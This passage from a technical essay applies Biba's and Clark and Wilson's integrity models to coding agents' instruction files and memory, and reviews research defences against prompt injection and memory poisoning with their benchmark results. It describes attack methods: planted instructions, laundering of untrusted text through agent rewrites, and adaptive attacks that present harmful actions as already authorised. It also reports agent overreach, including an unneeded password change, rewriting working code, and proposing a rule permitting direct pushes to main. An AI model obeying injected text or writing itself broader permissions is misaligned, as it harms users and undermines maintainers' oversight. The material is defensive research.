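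Under strict integrity, the operator has to choose the agent's level in advance. At level 2, the agent could edit AGENTS.md but couldn't read its notes or the page. At level 1, it could read and update its notes but couldn't read the page. At level 0, it could read the page but couldn't update its notes. Under the ring policy, an agent at level 1 could read the page and copy the claim into its notes, which would stay at level 1 despite their new content.

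Biba recommended giving a process the lowest integrity level its job requires. Fixing a bug doesn't require editing AGENTS.md, so the operator could start the agent at level 1. This would also guard against an agent that has read only trusted text but adds a bad rule on its own initiative, which the reading rules can't prevent. Biba left such internal faults to program verification, but nobody knows how to verify a language model in that way.

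### The fall to the lowest level

In the MITRE report, Biba wrote that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A process can lose access to files it needs by reading something else first, and it can recover only by starting again.

This is a serious problem for coding agents, which routinely read web pages, bug reports and other people's code. If the booking project's source code has level 2 because the maintainers review it, the agent can't edit the code once it has loaded its notes, let alone after reading about the date bug. The maintainers could treat the agent's branch as level 0 until they review and merge it. The agent could then write the fix, but it still couldn't make any tool call that needs a higher level, such as sending an e-mail.

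Starting again is easier for an agent than it was for the programs Biba had in mind, because a new session begins with an empty context. But the new session's integrity level also falls if it loads anything the old session wrote after reading the page. Compacting the conversation doesn't count as starting again, because the summary comes from the same untrusted text.

Computer-use agents face the problem as soon as they look at a screen. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that treating a whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. Its design instead masks content that other users have written. The model that proposes the masking rules sees the layout of a masked area and the length of each text in it, but not the words. An attacker's text can reach the main model if the masking misses something, and the agent may be unable to read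 a button if the masking hides too much.

### Separate processes and hidden values

Another approach is to split the work between two processes, one that reads the web page at level 0 and one that edits files at level 2. But when the first process reports what it found, reading the report lowers the second process as well. Under Biba's rule for calls between processes, if a call returns an answer, the two processes must have equal levels. This is because a process may call only processes at or below its own level, and returning an answer requires permission in both directions. The trusted process therefore has to handle the findings without reading them, or the design has to make an exception for very limited answers.

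Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that can do both. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The labels form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a defined combination. The lattice has trusted at the bottom and untrusted at the top, the reverse of Biba's ranking, and combining two labels takes the higher one:

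T ⊔ U = U.

The effect is the same as taking the minimum in Biba's model, because one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. FIDES tracks confidentiality with a separate set of labels.

Costa and colleagues compare FIDES with a basic design that combines the labels of everything in the context and gives the result to whatever the model produces. If the label is untrusted, the scaffold blocks any tool call with serious consequences. This is close to the low-water-mark policy with two levels. FIDES tries to keep the context trusted:

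1. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. For example, a policy might allow untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address.
3. If the main model needs information from the text, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.
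4. The main model can open a variable, but this normally makes its context untrusted. A policy can make an exception for answers of a narrow type, such as yes or no, which have no room for an injected instruction.

For the date bug, the main model could ask whether the page gives the machine's time zone as the cause. An attacker who controls the page could cause a false "yes" but couldn't use that answer to dictate a new line for AGENTS.md. But the protection depends on the question. If the main model asks whether to delete the rule about the payment code, the attacker could get the rule deleted with a single "yes".

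Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted prompt injections. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against the basic design without policy checks, and 21 against FIDES without them. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The advantage of FIDES was that it completed more of the users' tasks under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

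| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows how much an agent loses when it falls to the lowest level. Travel is an exception because most of its tools are allowed in untrusted contexts, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables reduced the number of tasks FIDES completed there. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic design with checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. Many of the banking tasks that still failed require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

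These results depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would target. The tests also left out the exception for narrow answers, so they don't show how safe that exception is.

### Labels that last between sessions

An agent's notes need to keep their labels when a later session loads them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save an invoice's details on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent could follow the user's instructions exactly and still pay the wrong person.

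SPA has the main model write a complete plan before any tool runs. A program checks the plan against the labels and then carries it out without returning any results to the main model. SPA stores each result with its label. When planning a later request, the main model sees a description of the result but not its contents. If the plan retrieves the contents, they keep their original label.

Each tool has a minimum integrity level for its inputs, which follows Biba's rule that less trusted data may not flow to a more trusted place. SPA also applies the rule to decisions, so a step that runs only because an untrusted value met some condition counts as untrusted. In the booking repository, Monday's time-zone claim would still have the web page's label on Tuesday, and SPA would reject a plan to write it into AGENTS.md.

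Girrens and Wang tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which spreads each task over two to five requests:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed, labels off | Tasks completed, labels on | Attacks succeeding, labels off | Attacks succeeding, labels on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

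Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, leaving four successes in 949 attack runs. The labels prevented those four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. About half of the runs with labels stopped because the plan broke a flow rule, typically by passing untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

The labels might be worth more against attacks designed for stored data. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning. Even when they turned the labels off and showed stored contents directly to the planner, 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Planning everything in advance would be awkward for debugging, where the next step often depends on the last test result.

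*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that keeps the model involved throughout the task. The design labels each piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its sources and its authority. Memory derived from other text gets the lowest authority among its inputs, a rule the paper identifies as Biba's low-water-mark policy. The model also counts as an input of the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the agent writes therefore starts with the lowest authority. The model may read it but can't use it to justify an action, and only the owner can raise its authority. The booking agent's notes would have level 0 under this design, even in a session that never opened a web page.

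ClawMMU also handles checkpoints, saved copies of an agent's state that a scaffold can restore. Suppose the developer learns that the page about the date bug is false, revokes it as a source, and then restores yesterday's checkpoint, which includes a note based on the page and a label that was valid at the time. ClawMMU keeps a revocation counter for each source outside the checkpoints. The note recorded the page's counter as 0, but the counter is now 1, so the scaffold rejects the old label and treats the note as new outside material.

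Before a tool call, ClawMMU checks where each security-relevant value came from. If the text of an edit to AGENTS.md counts as such a value, the agent would need the owner's approval to add any sentence of its own. Hu and colleagues have not yet built or tested ClawMMU. They plan to measure attack success, delays and how often the owner has to approve an action. Frequent approvals could be ClawMMU's main practical weakness, because all of the agent's own notes start at the lowest level.

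### Raising a level deliberately

Biba's rules can preserve or lower a text's integrity level, but maintainers sometimes need to raise it. If a maintainer confirms the time-zone claim by running the tests, she can endorse the line and put it in AGENTS.md at level 2. Clark and Wilson's model gives more detailed rules for such changes.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, shows the user the exact text and creates a new, trusted copy if she accepts it. The original stays untrusted. Text that the user pastes into the conversation also starts as untrusted, which is sensible because she may have copied it from a web page. *PerMIT* acknowledges that the protection depends on the single decision to accept, and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that a tired user may make that decision badly.

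The TMA-NM design, introduced in Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), requires at least two independent parties to confirm a promotion to a higher integrity level. Low-integrity data, such as a poisoned note, can't trigger its own promotion. A second confirmation should catch more mistakes, but it takes more time, and a developer working alone may have nobody to ask.

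Biba described another variant that records, for each file, the lowest integrity level of any information that could have affected it, but blocks nothing. A pull request that changes AGENTS.md could show this level next to the new line. If the level were 0, the maintainers would know that the agent had read outside material before writing the line, and they could ask where the claim came from.

### Defences outside the model

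*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses Biba's model to compare FIDES with other systems that check an agent's actions outside the language model. In this interpretation, an agent's integrity level drops when it reads untrusted text, and an agent at a low level may not authorise an important action. The level can rise again only through endorsement from a trusted channel.

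They point out that all these systems depend on somebody assigning the first labels correctly, and that none specifies this step well enough. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so forgetting a label creates a gap. In their view, the deepest problem is that many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted content, for example by adding a meeting to a calendar because an e-mail asks for it.

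Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent on part of AgentDojo. Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. They ran the standard attack and then an adaptive one, written with knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step.

| Condition | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
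| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack may have done worse because its milder wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and eight tasks in each of three environments. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds security tools of this kind. The result therefore gives some support to checks outside the model, but it doesn't test Biba's rules, because Progent doesn't track where the values in a tool call came from.

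### Whether one label captures the influence of one sentence

A single label on the whole context is supposed to account for the influence of any untrusted sentence in it. The label sets an upper limit on how far the output can be trusted, but it doesn't measure the sentence's effect. Suppose the page about the date bug contains one hostile sentence. Qu and colleagues' Judgment Integrity condition would compare the model's decision with and without that sentence, whereas the label is level 0 whether or not the sentence changed anything. If the agent reads the page and then runs the tests exactly as AGENTS.md requires, that tool call gets the same label as one that the hostile sentence caused.

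An upper limit is still useful for security, because any part of the context could affect the output and nobody can reliably tell which part did. Costa and colleagues call this kind of labelling sound but possibly too conservative. They cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. If the web page is irrelevant, the new response can have a higher label. This wouldn't help when the agent needs the rest of the page, because the hostile sentence would stay in the context with it.

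The label can also miss influence that carries no text out of the context. For example, the page might persuade the agent not to record a failed test. The next session would load nothing from the page and would start at its normal level, but without a warning it should have had. FIDES restricts direct flows of data and does not cover what the choice or order of tool calls can convey. Hu and colleagues argue that no label can capture how content influences the model's decision to call a tool, which is why ClawMMU checks the values in the call instead. SPA can label the decisions written into its plan, but only because the main model makes no more decisions once the plan is running.

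An agent can make a bad decision even when the label is correct and no outsider has influenced the agent. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In FIDES, GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because of its high amount, and it changed the password without opening the untrusted description. The context stayed trusted, so the policy allowed the change.

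## Clark and Wilson's controlled changes applied to agents

GPT-4o made a needless password change even though every label in FIDES was correct. Integrity levels control where a text may go, but they don't determine whether a change makes sense. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney focused on the change itself. They based their model on business practice, where a company has to protect its accounts from mistakes and fraud by its own staff as well as from outsiders.

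### Valid data and the procedures that change it

Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. *Constrained data items* are those whose integrity the system protects, such as a bank's account balances. *Unconstrained data items* are all other data, including what a clerk types. Only a *transformation procedure* may change constrained data, and it must leave the data valid. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that constrained data is valid when the procedure runs.

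Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example. A payment goes into two accounts, and the procedure makes both entries or neither, so the books balance before and after. Clark and Wilson call this a *well-formed transaction*. If a verification procedure has confirmed that the data is valid in its first state *S*₀, and every procedure *T* satisfies

Valid(*S*) ⇒ Valid(*T*(*S*)),

then the data stays valid after any number of changes.

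Balanced books can still record a payment for goods that never arrived, so the model also requires *separation of duty*. In purchasing, one person requests the goods, another issues the order, a third confirms delivery and a fourth authorises payment, so nobody can fake a purchase alone.

The system enforces this with *triples* of user, procedure and data. One triple might let a clerk run the payment procedure on the suppliers' accounts. The clerk can't edit those accounts with any other program or run the payment procedure on other accounts. Somebody also has to certify that each procedure keeps data valid, and that person isn't allowed to run it. Otherwise a programmer could certify a procedure with a hidden flaw and then use the flaw to steal.

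Thirty-eight specialists met in October 1987 to test the model. They judged it a useful first approximation that was neither fully consistent nor complete. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains their conclusions and a reprint of the original paper.

As noted in a summary of the workshop, the model has a two-level ranking like Biba's, with constrained data above unconstrained data. But Biba's read and write rules can only keep a text at its level or lower it, and they let a level 2 process make any change to AGENTS.md. Clark and Wilson specify how a text may move to a higher level, restrict which program may make the change, and can require a second person.

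### The nine rules in the booking repository

In the booking repository, AGENTS.md is constrained data and the agent's proposed edit is unconstrained data. The merge process is the transformation procedure, and the check that runs when the scaffold loads the file is the verification procedure. Clark and Wilson's model has five certification rules (C), which require somebody's judgement, and four enforcement rules (E), which the system applies automatically. They wanted enforcement rules to cover as much as possible, because certification is much harder.

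| Rule | What it requires | In the booking repository | Do common GitHub settings satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that constrained data is valid | A signature check at load time | No, the team has to add the check |
| C2 | Every procedure keeps valid data valid | Automated checks and review before a merge | Partly, since the result depends on the review |
| C3 | The list of permissions separates duties | The author of an edit can't approve it | Yes, if the agent has its own account |
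| C4 | Every procedure writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct the change | Git history and the pull request | Mostly, if nobody can rewrite the history of the main branch |
| C5 | A procedure turns any unconstrained input into valid data or rejects it | The maintainers merge or close the pull request | For format, with added checks, but not for meaning |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data | Branch rules block direct pushes | On GitHub, but not on a developer's disk |
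| E2 | The system enforces the triples | CODEOWNERS and branch rules tie reviewers to files | Yes, for merges |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user | GitHub login | For people, but not for an agent that uses a developer's login |
| E4 | Only the certifier changes the permissions, and the certifier can't run the procedure | An administrator sets the branch rules but doesn't merge | The first half only, since administrators can usually merge too |

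One working group concluded that transformation procedures are constrained data too. In the booking repository, CODEOWNERS, the workflow files and the checking scripts therefore need the same protection as AGENTS.md, since an agent that can edit them can change what counts as a valid edit.

C1 requires more than a signature check. According to Katzke and Ruthberg, verification has two parts, which for a warehouse might be balancing the stock records and then counting the items in the bins. For AGENTS.md, the equivalent of counting would be to run each command the file names and see whether it still works. The auditing group thought data becomes more doubtful the longer it goes unverified, and proposed recording the date of each verification and reporting missed checks. A weekly automated job could do both.

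### An accepted edit and a rejected one

Suppose the agent has its own account and proposes two edits to AGENTS.md in separate pull requests. In the first, it writes that the tests need the machine's clock set to UTC. GitHub authenticates the account (E3), a script checks the file's length and characters, and CODEOWNERS assigns a maintainer (E2). She runs the tests with the clock set to UTC and to another zone, and they fail only in the other zone. She approves the edit, which she didn't write (C3), and GitHub merges it and records the change and her approval (C4). A workflow signs the new version, which now holds the line as constrained data, so the load-time check accepts the file in the next session (C1).

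In the second pull request, the agent generalises from its own note about the one push the maintainer allowed, and writes that agents may push directly to the main branch. The edit passes the same login, length and character checks. The maintainer remembers that she allowed only one push, so she closes the pull request, and the approved AGENTS.md stays as it was (C5). The developer's laptop may still hold the agent's version, because nothing enforces E1 there. A strict signature check would stop the next session from loading it.

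The maintainer's test run strengthens the first approval more than a second reading would have. The workshop group on correspondence to reality considered it a weak separation of duty for two people to do the same thing, such as typing in the same figures, and a much stronger one for them to reach the same result by different methods. Two maintainers who read the same diff could both believe a plausible but false claim about time zones, but the test run doesn't depend on how convincing the claim is.

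### Two independent parties for a stored value

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) applies separation of duty to an agent's memory. It requires two independent parties to confirm a promotion, a rule Louck traces to Clark and Wilson's model.

His design, TMA-NM, assigns authority when the agent saves a memory, based on the channel through which the text arrived. Text from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action with real consequences, such as a payment. The agent's own text can only inform such an action, and outside text can't justify one. Anything derived from outside text is also labeled as outside text. This is meant to prevent *laundering*, in which outside text loses its label because the agent rewrites it, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm one another.

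Suppose the agent wants to act on a value *v*, such as an account number. Let *U*(*v*) be the set of outside memories that led to the value and *C*(*v*) the set of independent trusted parties that vouch for it. TMA-NM allows the action if

*U*(*v*) = ∅, or |*C*(*v*)| ≥ 2, or the user has just authorised this exact action.

The user's authorisation works only once. Two parties count as independent only if they have separate identities, administrators and data sources.

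Louck uses a formal model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two parties to prove that laundering can defeat any check that relies on a memory's content or on a record of what it came from. Louck also proves that the security property fails without labels fixed when each memory is written, and that it holds in all 3,270 reachable states with those labels and the two-party rule. A further machine check showed that no single step breaks the property, but Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of memories and sessions. All of these results assume that the system identifies every channel correctly. A trusted tool that an attacker controls would get the wrong label.

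Louck then compared the design with four alternatives on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeding | Laundered attacks succeeding | Legitimate, confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the text's trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Tracking what each memory came from | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control that treats stored memory as clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
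| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM's zeros follow almost directly from its rule, because the test program labeled every memory correctly. They show that the software applies the rule properly, but they tell us much less about a deployment where someone has to get the labels right. FIDES inspired the baseline in the fourth row, but that row doesn't evaluate FIDES itself, since a FIDES deployment could keep labels on stored memory.

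The 100% for TMA-NM covers only actions that two trusted parties had confirmed. If only one trusted party is available, the user has to approve the action herself, and Louck leaves open how often two are available in practice. In a test, 67% of attacks succeeded when two independent compromised parties vouched for the false value. When the two shared a data source, TMA-NM counted them as one and blocked every attack.

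This works well for an account number, which a company register and a bank can each confirm. For the time-zone line, the two confirmations might come from the maintainer's test run and a separate build server's log. No register can confirm that agents may push directly to the main branch. Two maintainers could both approve that line, but if both relied on the agent's explanation in the pull request, they would count as one under Louck's definition because they shared a source.

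### Four labels and one gate

*PerMIT*, a preprint from 2026, requires only one approval but also controls what the agent's main model can read. It labels each piece of stored text:

- *Typed* text comes directly from the user's keyboard.
- *Untrusted* text includes web pages, tool output, anything the user pastes, and summaries of these.
- *Confirmed* text is an exact copy of untrusted text that somebody approved at a gate for a named tool.
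- *Agent-composed* text is what the main model writes. Later sessions can read it, but it can't by itself authorise a sensitive tool call.

As in FIDES, the main model sees a placeholder instead of untrusted text. A second model with no tools can search and summarise the text, but the main model receives the result only as another placeholder. To put the web page's time-zone claim in AGENTS.md, the main model would pass a placeholder to the file tool, and the gate would show the exact sentence and its source for approval. The agent's own notes can stay readable because the model that writes them hasn't read any unapproved text.

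Two theorems describe what this achieves. Under *Action Integrity*, every value that reaches a sensitive tool either matches something the user typed or has the user's approval, word for word, for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, with the same typed input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted text. Let *D* be everything the user sees and decides at the gate, and *B* the agent's behaviour. Then

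*D*(*ρ*₁) = *D*(*ρ*₂) ⇒ *B*(*ρ*₁) = *B*(*ρ*₂).

Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays and what somebody decides there.

Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. The proofs assume that labels record the true source, that stored text can't change, and that the gate displays that text faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that each approval reflects what the user intends. The preprint states that a language model at the gate can violate this assumption, and that the proof doesn't establish that a deployed program matches the formal model.

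The experiments used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in memory in one session and triggers it in a later one. When a language model decided what the gate accepted, no attack succeeded on any of the seven main models. But when the gate accepted everything, attacks still succeeded only 0 to 10% of the time on the four main models tested that way. Most attacks therefore failed for other reasons, such as the second model returning clean text, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence about the deciding model's judgement. The deciding models also rejected 3 to 34% of harmless items. With Kimi-K2.5 as the main model, the average score on ordinary memory tasks was 91% with perfect gate decisions and 71% with one small deciding model.

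*PerMIT* also lets users share approved entries. Once enough users have confirmed an entry, others can use it without a prompt. A panel of later users settles disputes. In the calculations, requiring 14 confirmations instead of 3 reduced the upper limit on the risk of promoting a harmful entry by a factor of 58. Further confirmations helped little because the panel could still make mistakes, and the risk rose when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. The calculations use assumed rates for how often reviewers catch harmful text, so they don't predict how real reviewers would perform. Still, they suggest that the booking team would gain more from a different kind of check than from a fourth maintainer reading the same diff.

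An approval in this design covers an exact value and a tool, but not the task, the date or the other values in the same call. The preprint warns that values approved separately may be harmful together. Participants at the 1987 workshop raised the same problem when they asked whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. Many of them considered establishing this the hardest step in assuring a system.

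Instruction files have this problem too. One maintainer might approve the rule "Agents may merge a change once all tests pass", and another might approve "Agents may delete tests that no longer apply". Each rule is defensible alone, but together they let an agent delete a failing test and merge the change.

### Certifying what a sentence will do

C5 is the hardest rule to satisfy for an instruction file, because the procedure has to produce valid data or nothing for every possible input. A bank can certify its payment procedure because a program can calculate whether the books balance. For AGENTS.md, a program can check the format, size, characters and signer. But the maintainers mostly care about what the model will do after reading the file. Let *A*(*t*, *x*) be the actions the model takes on task *x* when the file contains text *t*, and *P*(*x*) the actions the maintainers would permit.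 The file is valid only if

*A*(*t*, *x*) ⊆ *P*(*x*) for every task *x*.

Nobody can list all the tasks, so tests can cover only a sample, and nobody has written down *P*(*x*) for most of them. The actions also depend on the model's version and the other text in its input, so a harmless line may become harmful after a model update. If a single merge lets an invalid line through, the next merge starts from an invalid file, and the argument that each valid state leads to another no longer applies.

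In 1987, the assurance group had similar doubts about ordinary software and questioned whether this step-by-step argument was sound for "any but toy systems". Someone in the audience replied that Boeing 747s fly without formal verification, and the summary adds that the planes had gone through assurance steps very similar in concept. A team could accept that kind of assurance for AGENTS.md and treat certification as good evidence instead of proof. It would then need repeated verification and an easy way to restore an earlier version, because some bad lines will get through.

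The maintainer who rejected the line about direct pushes knew what she had permitted, and no format check could have detected that. But Clark and Wilson expected somebody to certify a procedure once and then let it run. When a person's review is part of the procedure, every merge depends on a new judgement, so certifying the merge process in advance doesn't guarantee that any particular merge is valid. Reviewers also become less attentive with repetition. Even a careful maintainer can only guess how a model will apply a sentence to tasks she hasn't thought of, though she can improve the guess by running the agent on a few sample tasks with the old and new versions of the file.

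**A second model as checker.** Louck tested this on three models by having each one score stored text for maliciousness from 0 to 100. He then varied the score at which the system blocked an item:

| Blocking score | Laundered attacks succeeding | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100.0% |

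No setting both stopped the attacks and kept the agent useful, because laundered text and legitimate text both looked harmless. The sample was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The checkers in *PerMIT* had more information, because the gate gave them the user's instruction and the source as well as the text. Their better results may be partly due to this extra information, but they may also be partly due to how few attacks worked even with an open gate. The preprint does not establish how the checkers would perform against an attacker who searches for wording that gets past them.

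A checker also has to read the text it is judging, so the text can influence it. If the checker uses the same model as the agent, it may miss the same problems. A second model would help the booking team filter out obvious problems before the maintainer's review, but it is a poor substitute for the independent person that separation of duty requires.

Rules could be written in a restricted language, with the agent filling in a field such as "test time zone" from a fixed list of permitted values instead of writing a sentence. A test script would read the field and set the clock, so the model wouldn't have to interpret anything, and an attacker could use the field only to choose the wrong zone. A program can check every possible value, and even combinations of fields, which makes the procedure certifiable again.

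Few rules fit this form, just as few of the security rules in Yan's sample had a matching control in Claude Code. A free-text field would bring the original problem back, and a field for shell commands would be almost as open. A claim in the right format can also be false, which is why *PerMIT* keeps a web page summary untrusted even when it follows a fixed form. The maintainers could still move the time zone out of AGENTS.md and into a fixed-format field. The rule about direct pushes would remain a sentence that a person has to judge, and branch rules would block the push itself.

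## When agents are meant to maintain their own instruction files

The booking maintainers could keep agents' free text out of AGENTS.md by letting only people edit the file. But somebody then has to notice when a folder moves or a command stops working, and the agent often runs into the problem first. The case against write protection runs as follows:

1. Instructions help an agent only while they match the project, and projects keep changing.
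2. Agents are well placed to notice what has changed, because they read the code and run the commands.
3. Write protection stops agents from correcting the file.
4. So write protection makes the file less useful.

### What outdated instructions cost

Estimates of how often teams update these files vary widely. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories. About a quarter had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root, and 81.8% of those had edited their instructions since creating them. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that half of 155 AGENTS.md files had never changed, and Madatha found that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had only one commit. Zarzycki's repositories all had at least 1,000 stars, and the files in Madatha's survey had a median age of four months, so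 popularity and age probably explain part of the difference.

Frequent edits don't necessarily keep a file accurate. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 later commits to instruction files by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 modified existing ones and at most 19 removed any. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing README checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, it flagged at least one reference to a function, file or other piece of code that had since disappeared. The true rate could be higher or lower, because only 32 of the 50 flagged references that one researcher inspected were clearly outdated, but the checker also missed any reference that a later edit had introduced.

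The harm from an outdated line depends partly on whether anything fails when the agent follows it. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines that had become wrong when code moved, including a test command that named a folder the project no longer had. In 732 runs, two Claude models tried to fix 22 bugs with the line left outdated, corrected or removed. The models ran the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs but still fixed nearly every bug. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory and detected no extra effort for the other two lines.

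An outdated coding convention can do more damage, because following it may cause no error. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another, such as print instead of logging for messages. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

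Xu and Wu attribute this to the low authority of tool output, which is how the code reaches the model. Ranking tool output below instructions helps protect agents from injected text, but it also lets an outdated instruction override current code. Premise 1 is therefore well supported, at least for lines relevant to the agent's task.

### What agents notice and report

An agent can notice that its instruction file conflicts with the code without knowing which is out of date. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of Xu and Wu's 80 runs, but usually followed the file anyway. One reply described the existing code as going against CLAUDE.md. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs.

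In the tests with real outdated lines, agents used the old path in 133 runs. They found the current location or ran the right tests in 130 of these, typically within a few tool calls, but told the user about the mismatch in only 21. None suggested correcting the instruction file, and no agent edited it in any of the 732 runs. The agents could run commands without asking, so a lack of permission doesn't explain why they didn't edit it. But their task was to fix a bug, so the result doesn't show whether they would have corrected the file if asked.

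Whether the agent told the user about the problem seemed to depend on when it encountered it. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually ran the command to check its fix, and it reported the missing test folder in 17 of the 20. It never reported the folder in the 20 runs where it encountered the command earlier, while reproducing the bug.

An explicit request works much better. Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that the agent should point out each inconsistency. Both agents then reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

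This sentence could cause errors in other projects, because the code was right and the file was outdated in all 40 projects. If an agent had just broken a convention throughout the code, the next agent might copy the mistake. Xu and Wu also distinguish descriptions of the code from rules. Agents can check a description such as "We use print for messages" against the project, because it becomes false when the code changes. A code change doesn't make a rule such as "leave the payment code alone" false, so only the maintainers can say whether it still applies.

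### Files written by people and by models

An agent that notices a change may still write a poor instruction about it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 Python tasks from popular projects without instruction files and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written them. Each agent generated the model-written files from the code, using its maker's recommended command.

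| Tasks | Author of the file | Success rate compared with no file | p-value | Cost compared with no file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular projects | Model | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Less-known projects | Model | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Less-known projects | Developers | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

Neither developer-written nor model-written files clearly changed the success rate. The developers' files did better than the models' in a direct comparison (p = 0.038, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of file were equally effective). The size of that advantage is less clear, since the study's table implies about 4% and its introduction gives 7%. Using a stronger model to write the file didn't consistently help.

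The agents did follow the files. For example, they used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of a project's folders didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend that people include only requirements that agents need and can't find in the README. A team that follows this advice also has fewer lines to keep up to date.

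*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) is less negative, calling the evidence on instruction files mixed and citing a study in which AGENTS.md reduced agents' running time and output. Maintainers also want many things from the file that a success rate doesn't measure, such as keeping agents from changing the payment code.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about premise 2, because the models wrote each file in one pass before doing any work. An agent that has just found out why the tests fail may know something that isn't in the code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns against leaving a generated file unreviewed, and cites Anthropic's advice to update the file when, for example, Claude repeats a mistake.

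Agents already help maintain instruction files. Zarzycki found that 36.4% of the instruction sets had at least one later edit marked as a coding agent's work. The true share is probably higher, because not every tool adds a marker. The markers also don't show which lines the agent wrote.

### Agents that learn from their own attempts

Some researchers have built agents that revise their own input text as they gain experience. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, a method with three steps. An agent attempts tasks (generation), a model draws lessons from the attempts (reflection), and the useful lessons go into the input text for later tasks (curation).

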